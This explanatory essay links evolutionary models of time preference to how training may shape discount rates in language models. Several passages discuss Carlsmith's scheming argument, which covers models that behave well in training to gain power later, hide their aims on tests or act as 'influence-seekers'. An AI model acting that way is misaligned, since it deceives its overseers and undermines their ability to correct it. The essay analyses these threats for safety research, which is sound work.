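# Evolutionary theories of time preference as a guide to how training sets discount rates

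## What is a discount rate, and where could a trained model get one?

Time preference is an agent's tendency to value a reward less the later it comes. People show it when they take a smaller sum of money today over a larger one next month. Pigeons, rats and monkeys tend to choose a small portion of food at once over a larger one after a delay, even when waiting would bring them more food overall, as Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?*, a comparison of how biology, economics and machine learning treat such choices. Biologists have asked why natural selection would make an animal impatient. Artificial agents now face similar choices. A language model working on software can stop at the first fix that seems to work or keep testing, and any inclination it has either way came from its training.

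### Discount functions and discount rates

A discount function gives the weight an agent puts on a reward at each delay, starting at 1 for no delay and falling as the delay grows. An agent that gives a weight of 0.9 to a reward due in a year values 100 dollars then as much as 90 dollars now. The discount rate is the proportional speed at which the function falls at a given delay (mathematically, the negative slope of its logarithm). How long an agent should wait also depends on how the reward grows, and Tannira and Bettencourt show that it should keep waiting as long as the reward grows proportionally faster than the discount function falls. If a store of food builds up by the same amount every day and a forager discounts at 5 percent a day, the best day to eat it is the twentieth, because one more day would then add 5 percent to the store.

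Exponential discounting means discounting at the same rate at every delay. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods by which a program learns from rewards, usually discounts this way. The algorithm multiplies a reward by a number called gamma for each step of delay, so a reward t steps away has the weight gamma to the power t. With a gamma of 0.99, the weight drops by one percent per step, reaching one half after about 69 steps and one thousandth after about 690.

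Hyperbolic discounting means discounting at a rate that falls as the delay grows. The usual formula is 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k sets the steepness. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite a large body of experiments in which people and animals discount this way. In their example, many people offered a million dollars now or 1.1 million tomorrow would take the million. Offered a million in 365 days or 1.1 million in 366, many of the same people would wait the extra day. An agent shows this kind of preference reversal when it chooses the larger, later reward while both are distant but switches to the smaller, sooner one when it is near.

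The formula reproduces the switch. With k at 0.2 per day, 1.1 million dollars tomorrow is worth about 917,000 dollars now, which is less than a million today. When both offers are a year further away, they are worth about 14,800 and 13,500 dollars respectively, so the larger, later one is preferred. An exponential discounter who prefers the million today to 1.1 million tomorrow will prefer the earlier million however far away both offers are, because each extra day of delay reduces value by the same fraction.

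One reason to discount a future reward is that it may never arrive. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a pending reward disappears, given that it hasn't already. If the hazard rate is constant and the agent knows it, the chance of collecting the reward falls exponentially with the delay, and so should the weight the agent gives it. Fedus and colleagues therefore interpret gamma as the agent's probability of surviving each step to reach the next, so a gamma of 0.99 suits an environment with a one percent risk per step. Sozou showed in 1998 that an agent unsure of the hazard rate can have a hyperbolic discount function instead.

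### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Developers then fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses. Neither stage contains a delayed reward in the ordinary sense, but both could pass on human time preferences, because people wrote the text, and a network that predicts well what impatient people say and do has learned something about impatience.

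The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a task, a scoring procedure turns the response into a number (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from a separate network fitted to people's preferences, an automatic check such as a set of software tests, or another language model. In many set-ups, the model receives the whole reward at the end of the response, with no separate reward for earlier tokens.

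With a single reward at the end, a gamma below 1 penalizes length. At 0.99 per token, a correct 1,000-token answer would earn about 1/23,000 as much as a correct one-token answer. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set gamma to 1, which means no discounting. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that this avoids putting long completions at a disadvantage to short ones. One exception is the method in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies a gamma below 1 to reasoning tokens, but not to the final answer, in order to shorten the reasoning.

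### What counts as an episode

Yang and colleagues treat one complete response, from the first token to the last, as an episode. This unit is convenient for engineers, but the period that training pushes a model to care about need not end there. In a study of whether models might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode" (Carlsmith (2023), *Scheming AIs*). The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers choose to call an episode and reward at the end of, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively penalises the model for failing to optimise, because consequences in that period affect how training adjusts the model. If a training run lasts from January to July, an incentivized episode in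 it may well be far shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, since no adjustment can have responded to anything that happened after the run.

What we would naturally call an episode can differ from the incentivized episode in ways that are hard to see from the outside. Carlsmith describes an agent that each day can either take one point for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent, with each day counting as an episode. Simple agents that learn by policy gradients, which directly raise the probability of actions that earned reward, learn to take the point, so for them the incentivized episode is one day. Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, can under some settings learn to give the points away almost 90 percent of the time, even though the algorithm is designed to ignore later days' rewards. In pretraining,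 the incentivized episode is likewise longer than the prediction of a single token, because the usual network architecture lets training reward computation at one token that helps predict later ones. The incentivized episode is the one that matters for time preference, because training does not directly discourage a model from ignoring what happens after it.

### Three things called discounting

The word "discounting" covers a setting in an algorithm, a property of a model's aims and a summary of its choices.

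The training discount factor, gamma, is a setting the developer chooses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts it with the discount factor in economics, which represents a person's real willingness to trade the present for the future. In reinforcement learning, a gamma below 1 also keeps endless sums of reward finite and helps the algorithm settle on an answer, so engineers often treat it as a setting to tune.

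Goal discounting is the weight that the trained model's own goals give to later outcomes. It need not match gamma, and the weight need not drop to zero when the episode ends. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes, and the model ends up with the goal of getting as many gold coins as possible over all time. A model with that goal might get just as much reward in training as one with the narrower goal.

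The revealed discount rate is the rate an observer infers from an agent's choices. It reflects both the agent's discounting and everything else that makes waiting more or less attractive. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that slower growth of rewards looks exactly like steeper discounting, so food, which spoils, should appear more heavily discounted than money even if the person discounts both alike.

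The three can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Developers train a coding model with gamma at 1, but to save computing time they give no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. (ThinkPrune, one of the methods in Yang and colleagues' survey, uses a similar cutoff and tightens it over successive rounds.) On a typical bug, the model can write a quick patch in 1,000 tokens that works 60 percent of the time, or a careful one in 5,000 tokens that works 90 percent of the time. The careful patch exceeds the limit and earns nothing, so writing the quick one becomes a habit. If the habit persists after release, when no limit applies, an observer who explains it by exponential discounting will infer a gamma of 0.9999 per token or lower, even though the training gamma was always 1. The model may simply have learned one way of fixing bugs, and its goals may not involve discounting at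 all.

It is an assumption that the habit would outlast the limit. The other half of the case, in which a model learns to hurry although the algorithm does no discounting, is close to common practice. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with a hint after each guess that the number was larger or smaller. The best strategy is to halve the range every time, which takes about 5.6 guesses. Lower values of gamma brought the model closer to that figure. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, in effect fixes gamma at 1 when developers apply it to tasks with many turns, and Liu and colleagues note that its users get efficient agents by tuning the maximum number of turns instead. Someone who saw only the short games could not tell which method had produced them.

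### Why biologists' models are relevant

A gamma of 1 means no discounting, so it cannot explain any impatience a language model shows. Developers also don't write a discount rate into a model's goals. If those goals discount the future, the discounting came from the pretraining text or from later training that adjusted the weights based on the model's behavior.

Evolution is the best-studied case of an outer process that shaped the time preferences of the agents it produced. Pigeons whose way of weighing the future led them to leave more descendants passed it on, so it became more common. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, economists mostly take the discount rate as a given preference and engineers pick it for convenience, while biologists derive it from death rates and population growth using life history theory, which deals with the timing of growth and reproduction.

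Some writers on AI already describe training as a kind of selection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that patterns of computation inside a model gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads the training process to strengthen them. This is a general account of motives and does not derive discount rates. Applying the biologists' results to training is a further inference, and it must be justified separately for each cause of impatience, because training adjusts one network instead of breeding a population.

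The human case is also a reason not to infer a model's horizon directly from its training. Evolution has run for a few billion years, so it cannot have selected for anything that happens a trillion years from now, yet Carlsmith observes that some people try to influence outcomes that remote. Part of the explanation may be what he calls slack, the room that a selection process leaves for behaviour that scores below the maximum. He thinks evolution has so far left humans quite a lot of it. How much slack training leaves a model is uncertain, and probably differs between stages of training.

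Which causes of impatience in animals have a counterpart in training, and how would each affect a trained model's goals? The answer matters for safety because of what Carlsmith calls scheming, in which a model performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. A model has that motive only if it cares about what happens after the episode ends, and cares enough for the later gain to outweigh what it gives up now by behaving well. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model of somewhat more than human ability that understands its own situation and was trained by standard methods. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* argues that a model that wants reward only on the current episode would probably reveal this on a test that honestly offered it reward for misbehaving, because it loses nothing if its developers then decide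 not to release it. A model that also wants reward on later episodes has a reason to hide its aims. The essay rates wanting reward only on the current episode as somewhat more likely in the near future, at 55 percent among models that pursue reward for its own sake. It also allows for a model whose aims extend past the episode but only a short way ahead in calendar time. Such a model would not resist a change to its goals, because the effects would come after the period it cares about.

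## Why would natural selection make animals impatient?

An animal that puts off breeding may die before it gets the chance. The economist Irving Fisher gave early death as a reason for human impatience in 1930, and the same reason applies to any animal. A second reason, from biology, is population growth. In a growing population, offspring born early begin breeding sooner, so an early birth leads to more descendants than a late one. Together, these effects mean that natural selection favours discounting at the population's growth rate plus its death rate, if each animal's luck is independent of the others'. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive this result, which is central to the field, from a model that tracks births and deaths by age.

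### Births, deaths and the growth factor

Time in the model passes in equal periods, and offspring inherit their parent's pattern of breeding. The birth schedule gives the average number of offspring an animal has at each age: x1 at age 1, x2 at age 2, and so on up to the last breeding age. After breeding, every animal, newborns included, survives to the next period with the same probability S. Under mild conditions, the population settles into steady growth whatever mix of ages it starts with. Every age group then multiplies by the same number each period, called the growth factor, g. A g of 1.1 means growth of 10 percent per period.

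The growth factor follows from the birth schedule and the survival rate. Under steady growth, the animals now aged 2 are the survivors of last period's age-1 group. That group was smaller than today's by a factor of g, and only a fraction S of it survived. For every animal aged 1 there are therefore S/g animals aged 2, (S/g)² aged 3, and so on. Adding up their births gives x1 + x2(S/g) + x3(S/g)² + ... newborns for each animal aged 1. A fraction S of the newborns will survive to form the next age-1 group, which must be g times as large as the present one. So g equals S times that sum. Dividing both sides by S, and writing Φ (the Greek letter phi) for g/S, gives

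Φ = x1 + x2/Φ + x3/Φ² + ...

A heritable type that grows faster than its rivals will eventually make up almost the whole population. If all types face the same survival rate, the type with the highest Φ grows fastest. On the right-hand side of the equation, the weight on a birth falls by a factor of Φ for every period of delay, so a birth now is worth Φ births one period later. This is exponential discounting at a rate of ln Φ per period. Since Φ is g divided by S, this rate is the growth rate, ln g, plus the death rate, −ln S.

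Suppose animals breed at two ages at most, and one type has the birth schedule (1, 2), meaning one offspring at age 1 and two at age 2. The equation becomes Φ = 1 + 2/Φ, and its positive solution is Φ = 2. A second type with the schedule (0.5, 3) has half a birth fewer at age 1 and one more at age 2. Its Φ is also 2, so the two types grow at the same rate. A third type with the schedule (0.5, 3.5) has one and a half more births at age 2 than the first type, for the same loss at age 1. Its Φ is about 2.14, so it grows about 7 percent faster per period than the other two. If it starts as one percent of the population, it will make up roughly 90 percent after 100 periods.

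Counting lifetime offspring would rank the first two types differently. With a survival rate of 0.8, a newborn of the (1, 2) type can expect 2.08 offspring over its life, and a newborn of the (0.5, 3) type can expect 2.32. Yet both types grow by 60 percent per period, because the second type's extra offspring come late, when each is a smaller addition to a larger population.

An animal need not think about reproduction for selection to shape its choices. Robson and Samuelson assume that selection gave people tastes for food, shelter and status that reflect how these goods affected reproduction in the past. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) shows how the discounting of births carries over to resources. In its example, an animal divides a fixed stock of resources between two breeding ages, and each extra unit used at one age adds fewer births than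 the unit before. Growth is fastest when the division maximises births at the first age plus discounted births at the second, where the discount weight is the survival probability divided by the growth factor. If births rise with the square root of food and a later birth has half the weight of an earlier one, the animal should eat four fifths of its food at the first age, compared with half if there were no discounting.

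### Why a higher death rate may change nothing

The death rate is part of the discount rate, so it seems that a more dangerous world should make animals more impatient. But the survival rate S doesn't appear in the equation for Φ, which depends only on the birth schedule. If S falls for every animal at every age, growth falls by exactly as much as mortality rises. Robson and Samuelson point out this cancellation. For the schedule (1, 2), the figures per period are:

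| Survival rate | Growth factor | Growth rate | Death rate | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.470 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.916 | 0.693 |

One birth now is worth two births a period later in all three rows, even though the first population is growing fast and the last is dying out. A uniform danger reduces the descendants of early and late births alike. The late breeder is more likely to die before breeding, but the early breeder's offspring, which would have been multiplying in the meantime, also die more often.

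The cancellation fails if only some members of a population face the extra danger. Their survival falls, but the growth of the population they compete with hardly changes, so g/S rises. This may explain Wilson and Daly's finding that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with high mortality tend to have children earlier, which Robson and Samuelson mention as consistent with higher discount rates.

The trade-off also depends on how a population stops growing. If crowding raises everyone's death rate until numbers are constant, the trade-off doesn't change, but if crowding reduces births instead, the birth schedule changes and so does Φ. In the first row of the table, 80 percent survive each period. If crowding cuts births at both ages by the same proportion until growth stops, then g is 1, S is 0.8 and Φ is 1.25. A birth now is then worth only 1.25 births a period later, and in this case a safer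 life does make animals more patient.

Comparisons between species suggest that mortality can have a lasting effect on patience. Birds suffer less predation than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size. Robson and colleagues note that birds also invest more in maintaining their bodies and rearing their young, and may live even longer than lower predation would directly explain. This is more consistent with births adjusting than with deaths adjusting, although birds and mammals differ in many other ways.

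### From Fisher's interest rate to Rogers's 2 percent

The growth term goes back to a different Fisher, the biologist Ronald Fisher, who also wrote in 1930. He compared a newborn to a loan that its future offspring repay. He defined the population's growth rate as the interest rate at which the present value of the newborn's expected offspring equals one, a definition Collins quotes in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*. Dividing the equation above by Φ gives the same condition. Fisher also noticed that even in sparsely settled countries, populations did not seem to grow nearly as fast as money earned interest.

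Economists took up the question sixty years later. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, studied how much one generation saves for the next in a population that has grown to the most its environment can support. They found that selection favours people who act as if they weighted every generation's welfare per head equally. Such people save at the rate that gives the highest lasting consumption per person, which economists call the golden rule. If the population is growing, savings have to grow at least as fast to provide the same amount for each descendant, so the discount rate on resources equals the population growth rate. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population figures since 1500 to put this rate between zero and a few percent per year.

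Hansson and Stuart assumed that children are genetically identical to their parents. The anthropologist Alan Rogers dropped that assumption in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). He considered a mother who gives up something now to benefit her daughter a generation later, when the daughter will be the age the mother is today. The daughter will then have as many breeding years ahead of her as the mother has now. But she carries only half of her mother's genes, so a gene for making such investments will spread only if the daughter gains at least twice what the mother gives up.

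A factor of two per generation is a discount rate of ln 2, or about 0.69. Rogers took a generation length of 28.9 years from data on Taiwan in 1906 and assumed no long-run population growth. This gave a discount rate of 2.4 percent per year, close to long-term real interest rates. If offspring are genetically identical to their parents, the factor of two disappears, leaving Hansson and Stuart's result.

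Rogers also found that the overall level of mortality had little effect on his discount function, which was nearly the same whether women lived 20 years on average or 80. This resembles the cancellation in Robson and Samuelson's model but has a different source. Rogers held population growth at zero, so a high death rate had to come with a high birth rate, which made a delayed benefit more valuable to those who lived to receive it. In Robson and Samuelson's model, if growth were held at zero and births adjusted, the discount rate would equal the death rate.

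Robson and Szentes (2008) showed in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a published comment on Rogers's article, that the 2 percent figure does not follow. Rogers's formula requires that mothers actually make the kind of transfer he describes, and that the amount be set so that giving slightly more or less would make no difference. A 20-year-old mother with a newborn would have to save for 20 years to make the transfer when her daughter reaches the age she is now, and a 30-year-old mother would have to save for 30. A factor of two is 3.5 percent per year over 20 years and 2.3 percent over 30. No single interest rate can meet both conditions, so most transfers of this kind would be zero or as large as possible, and would not determine a discount rate.

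Robson and Szentes showed that the problem is real with an example in which individuals live to age 3 at most and receive all their resources at age 2. Mothers save for their newborns, who use the savings at age 1. Rogers's argument requires mothers to save for a daughter to use at age 2, but they do so only if savings multiply by at least twice the population's growth factor. The rate at which mothers trade present for future resources depends on both the genetic factor of one half and how resources affect survival at different ages.

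Robson and Szentes found two further faults. Rogers measured the value of a child by its expected future births, as if all children had the same prospects, when the point of a transfer is to improve the prospects of the child who gets it. He also left out the chance that the daughter dies before the return arrives. They kept his general method, in which evolved preferences reflect each relative's contribution to the future population, but rejected the claim that it leads to a particular interest rate.

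Robson and colleagues conclude from a 2012 model that sexual reproduction may well make people more patient. In the model, parents choose between their own survival and that of their newborns. Because each child has only an even chance of carrying a parent's rare gene, selection favours parents who keep more for themselves than they would under asexual reproduction. These parents live longer, so they have more reason to care about their later years. Rogers's factor of two is therefore not a reliable reason to expect a higher discount rate.

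### The gap between prediction and measurement

Adding the population growth rate to the mortality rate predicts a low discount rate for humans. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates, based on present-day hunter-gatherers, that yearly mortality in our evolutionary past ranged from 1 percent for ten-year-olds to 4 percent for sixty-year-olds. Average population growth over about two million years must have been close to zero. The predicted discount rate is therefore 1 to 4 percent a year, but studies of people today have estimated rates as high as 12 to 20 percent.

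The size of the gap depends on which measurements one accepts. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a review of experiments in which the average discount rate was about 33 percent a year, with great uncertainty and large differences between contexts. Economists who model whole economies typically use about 5 percent. Experiments measure a revealed discount rate, which may reflect much besides an evolved preference.

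Robson and Samuelson attribute the gap to aggregate risk, which affects everyone at once, as a drought or an epidemic does. Idiosyncratic risk affects individuals independently. The two have different effects on growth even when the average outcome is the same. Suppose a population multiplies by 1.5 in good periods and by 0.5 in bad ones, and both are equally likely. The arithmetic mean of the two factors is 1, but one good and one bad period together multiply the population by 0.75, or about 0.87 per period (the geometric mean). After ten good and ten bad periods, the population is less than 6 percent of its original size. If half of the animals instead had a good period and half a bad one every time, the population would stay the same size.

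If the schedule is again (1, 2) and survival at every age is 0.75 in good periods and 0.25 in bad ones, the growth factor is 1.5 or 0.5 respectively. The growth rate and death rate are 0.405 and 0.288 in a good period, and −0.693 and 1.386 in a bad one. They add up to 0.693 in both. Because the shocks change survival equally at all ages, their effects on the growth and death rates cancel, as described above, and the trade-off between early and late births stays the same. Long-run growth, however, falls to −0.144. Adding this to the death rate implied by average survival, 0.693, would give a discount rate of 0.549, which is too low.

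So common shocks don't make selection favour steeper discounting than it would in a steady world with the same average survival. They reduce long-run growth but not the discount rate, so the discount rate exceeds growth plus expected mortality. The excess also depends on how one averages mortality. Averaging the death rates of good and bad periods, instead of averaging survival first, gives 0.837, and adding growth of −0.144 brings the total back to 0.693.

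Human populations may well have grown in this uneven way. Present-day hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2 percent a year, which they could not have kept up for two million years. Gurven and Kaplan, who collected the mortality estimates, suggest that long stretches of growth may have alternated with sudden crashes. *Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins, 2013) explains that if the crashes left each age group's share of the population unchanged, the discount rate would reflect growth in the good times rather than the long-run average of zero.

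Population growth of 2 percent plus mortality of 1 to 4 percent gives a discount rate of 3 to 6 percent a year. This is in line with the rates in models of whole economies, but well short of 12 percent. With mortality at 4 percent, the population would have to grow by 8 percent a year between crashes, doubling about every nine years, for the discount rate to reach 12 percent. Aggregate risk therefore explains at most part of the gap. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, claim only that the theory can account for "moderate modern observations" of time preference.

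Researchers disagree about how much shared risk slows growth. Robatto and Szentes showed that shared and independent risks lead to the same long-run growth if births and deaths happen continuously, at rates that do not depend on age. In an example from Heller and Robson (2020), *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, the yearly birth rate is 5 percent with a probability of one tenth and otherwise zero. With no deaths, the population grows at 0.5 percent a year whether animals switch between the two rates independently or all together. Under these conditions, the discount rate exactly equals average growth plus the average death rate, so shared risk cannot explain the gap. Robson and Robalino report that the two kinds of risk generally do affect growth differently when births and deaths depend on age, as they do in humans, though independent risk does not always lead to faster growth.

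### Extinction risk

Extinction is the extreme case of a risk that everyone shares. Growiec and Prettner ask how it should affect discounting, assuming a constant yearly chance of extinction and a separate chance that each individual dies. If these chances are 0.1 percent and 2 percent, and births keep the population constant, a selfish individual should discount at about 2.1 percent a year, because either event ends their consumption. Someone who cares equally about all members of their family line should discount at only 0.1 percent, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

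They also consider a "selfish gene" case, in which a birth only partly makes up for a death because a child carries about half of a parent's genes. If births count for half as much as deaths in the exponent of their formula, the discount rate is about 1.1 percent. Extinction risk adds to the rate in every case. As a result, people who believe extinction is more likely have less reason to invest in preventing it, which is what the paper's title refers to.

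In the selfish-gene case, Growiec and Prettner calculate what would maximise the expected welfare of a genetic line. They do not model competition between types, so their result does not predict what natural selection would favour. An event that kills everyone ends patient and impatient lines alike, so it has no effect on which type is more common in the histories where the species survives. Collins makes the same point about a population that either doubles or dies out, noting that time preferences no longer matter if everyone is wiped out. Extinction risk may be a good reason for a person to discount the future, but if all types share it equally, selection would not favour discounting for it.

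### Discounting that depends on age

So far the discount rate has been the same at every age, but it can differ if shocks affect some ages more than others. Robson and Samuelson found that selection favours a discount rate that falls with age when shocks are small and equally variable at every age but do not hit all ages at once. If the shocks instead affect the survival of newborns according to the age of their parents, the discount rate can rise with age.

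Rogers also found that discount rates should vary over life. Using birth records from 19th-century Utah, he calculated yearly rates for a 20-year-old woman choosing between a benefit now and one at a later age. The rates were 5.9 percent from age 20 to 25, 5.0 percent from 25 to 30, 1.2 percent from 30 to 35 and 0.7 percent from 35 to 40, so a benefit at 40 would be worth about half as much to her as the same benefit at 20. The numbers rest on the method that Robson and Szentes criticised, but they show how a falling rate can arise without hyperbolic discounting. A researcher who tested only 20-year-olds would see the discount rate drop as the delay grew, and might well fit a hyperbola to the results.

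A hyperbolic discounter discounts the next few years most steeply whatever her age, which is why her preferences reverse as she gets older. In Rogers's model, the rate instead depends on which years of her life the woman is discounting. She discounts the years from 35 to 40 at about 0.7 percent when she is 20 and at about the same rate when she is 35, so her ranking of two rewards with fixed dates never changes. Robson and Samuelson reach the same conclusion for their own model. If waiting from age 9 to age 10 is the better choice as seen from age 1, it is still the better choice at age 5 or 9.

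The preference reversals that experimenters observe in people and animals must then have another cause. Robson and Samuelson discuss models by Sozou and by Dasgupta and Maskin that attribute a bias towards the present to uncertainty about whether or when a reward will arrive. Robson and Samuelson mainly object that both models measure evolutionary success by total undiscounted consumption, whereas in a growing population an early birth counts for more than a late one even when both are certain.

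## What in training plays the part of births, deaths and population growth?

Robson and Samuelson's objection to Sozou is about how to measure success, and how much of the biology applies to training depends on the same issue. A reinforcement learning algorithm adds up the rewards in an episode and uses this total, called the return, to adjust the weights. With gamma at 1, a reward at the start of the episode adds as much to the return as the same reward at the end. The return therefore resembles an animal's lifetime number of offspring more than the growth rate of its family line.

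### How training chooses between an early and a late reward

Suppose that in every episode a model can either take a reward of 1 early or wait for a reward of 1.2 near the end, and that it waits with probability p. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With two options, p depends only on z, the score for waiting minus the score for not waiting, and p = 1/(1 + e^−z).

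A policy-gradient algorithm changes z in proportion to the effect that a small change in z would have on the expected return. This gives

change in z = η × p(1 − p) × (L − E)

where L and E are the expected returns from the late and the early reward, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The option with the higher expected return gains, in proportion to the difference. Starting from an even chance, with η at 1, z rises by 0.05 and the probability of waiting rises from 50 to about 51.2 percent.

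A change in z has less effect on p when p is close to 0 or 1, so the speed at which p itself changes contains the factor p(1 − p) twice. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this squared form for GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. One of the two factors disappears under the natural gradient, a variant that measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. Then

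rate of change of p = η × p(1 − p) × (L − E)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a heritable type's share of a population changes. With η set to 1, it gives the change in the share p of patient animals in a population where they multiply at rate L and impatient ones at rate E. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive a version for any number of options, in which each option's share grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The ordinary gradient moves p in the same direction but spreads rare behaviour more slowly than the natural gradient does. When only 10 percent of responses wait, p rises about eleven times more slowly.

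Börgers and Sarin proved a version of this correspondence in 1997 for a simple learning rule, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) says that standard learning rules approach the replicator equation as their steps become very small. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) links the natural policy gradient to a discrete-time version of the equation. All of this work treats one agent's action probabilities as if they were shares of a population, which *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the population-policy equivalence.

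In a real language model, the same weights influence many choices at once, so the equation is only an approximation. Rad and colleagues tested one of its predictions by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks with a grader that made errors at controlled rates. As predicted, accuracy rose when the grader passed correct programs more often than wrong ones, and fell when it passed wrong ones more often.

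The correspondence looks like this:

| In a population | In training |
|---|---|
| Heritable type | Behaviour that the model sometimes produces |
| Share of the population | Probability of the behaviour |
| Births at each age | Rewards at each step |
| Death | Early end of the episode |
| Growth while a late breeder waits | No counterpart within an episode |
| Mutation | Random variation among sampled responses |

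None of these papers derives discount rates, so what follows about time preference is an inference from their equations.

### Why an early reward earns no interest

The usual algorithms adjust the weights after an episode has ended. A behaviour that earned a reward at step 1 has not become more common by step 100 of the same episode, and the early and late rewards enter the same update. This makes an annual plant a better comparison than a long-lived animal. All the plant's seeds germinate the following spring, whether it produced them in June or in August, so the type that leaves the most surviving seeds increases in number fastest.

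In the biological model, the types with birth schedules (1, 2) and (0.5, 3) do equally well in a growing population, whatever the survival rate. If the numbers are instead rewards at the first and second steps of an episode, and the episode continues to the second step with probability S, the expected returns are 1 + 2S and 0.5 + 3S, so which is higher depends on S.

| S | Return from (1, 2) | Return from (0.5, 3) | Training favours |
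|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | The later rewards |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 | The later rewards |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | The earlier rewards |

A reward now is worth 1/S rewards one step later, so the discount rate is −ln S, which is the death rate and doesn't depend on growth. Here a uniform danger also raises the discount rate, because an early reward has no offspring whose deaths could offset the risk of losing the late one. The closest biological case is a population in which crowding keeps the size constant by reducing births. The discount rate there also equals the death rate.

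Developers can restore a growth term by choosing a gamma below 1. A gamma of 0.9 affects the trade-off between earlier and later rewards in the same way as a population that grows by 11 percent per step. For language models, though, gamma is usually 1.

Designers can also write growth into the reward. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) did something like this in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated worlds where agents forage, reproduce and die. They rewarded each agent for the survival and reproduction of the genes it carries, including copies in its relatives, so that learning alone would push agents towards evolutionary success. If such a reward also counts later descendants, an early birth can earn more than a late one. Ordinary rewards for passing a software test or pleasing a user don't include this kind of growth.

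### Shared bad luck

Shared risk slows a population's growth because growth factors multiply from one period to the next. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that after many natural-gradient updates, an action's probability is proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of the sum of its returns, each multiplied by the step size. Because this formula adds returns, variation around the same average doesn't make an action less probable. If two options start equally probable, one that returns 1.5 in ten updates and 0.5 in ten others ends up as probable as one that returns 1 every time. A population with the same varying growth factors would shrink. The extra discounting that Robson and Samuelson derive from shared risk should therefore be absent from training that adds returns in this way.

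GRPO is a partial exception. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) explains that the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the early option always earns 1, while waiting earns 3 with a probability of 40 percent and otherwise nothing, for a higher average of 1.2. If chance affects each response independently and groups are large, GRPO favours waiting. But if all responses to a prompt share the same luck, perhaps because an outage hits all of them, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gain or loss and leaves only its direction. Waiting loses on 60 percent of prompts, so GRPO pushes the model towards the early reward. Shared risk can therefore produce apparent impatience in training, but the cause is how often waiting loses rather than the slower growth that matters in biology.

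### Where copies can multiply

Growth favours early rewards only if successful behaviour can multiply before the late rewards arrive. This doesn't happen within an ordinary episode, but it can happen in the larger processes around training.

In population-based training, developers train many models in parallel and periodically replace the weakest with copies of the strongest. Suppose they do this every 1,000 steps, while a single task lasts 10,000. A model that earns a reward at step 500 can have copies by step 1,000, and those copies can earn rewards and be copied in turn. A model that waits until step 9,000 has earned no reward before then, so the developers may overwrite it first. If success doubles the number of copies in each round, a delay of one round leaves a model with half as many eventual copies. This amounts to a discount rate of 0.69 per round, until the copies have filled all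 the places. The effect disappears if the developers compare models only after complete tasks. Models that learn quickly still have an advantage, but it comes from their progress over the whole run, not from the timing of rewards within a task.

Developers also select among finished models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that companies test a model before release and change the training if they dislike the results. This selection may favour patience. When a test offers reward for misbehaving, a model that takes the reward is less likely to be released than an "influence-seeker", the essay's term for a model that forgoes the reward to keep its influence over later behaviour. If developers build the next model from the released one's weights or data, its traits can reach several successors, and releasing it earlier can increase their number.

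The clearest case of compounding is model output that becomes training data. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* describes "self-evolutionary" training, in which a model learns repeatedly from material it has generated. A pattern in one round's output can become more common in the next round's. Text that people publish with the help of a released model can also enter the training data of later models.

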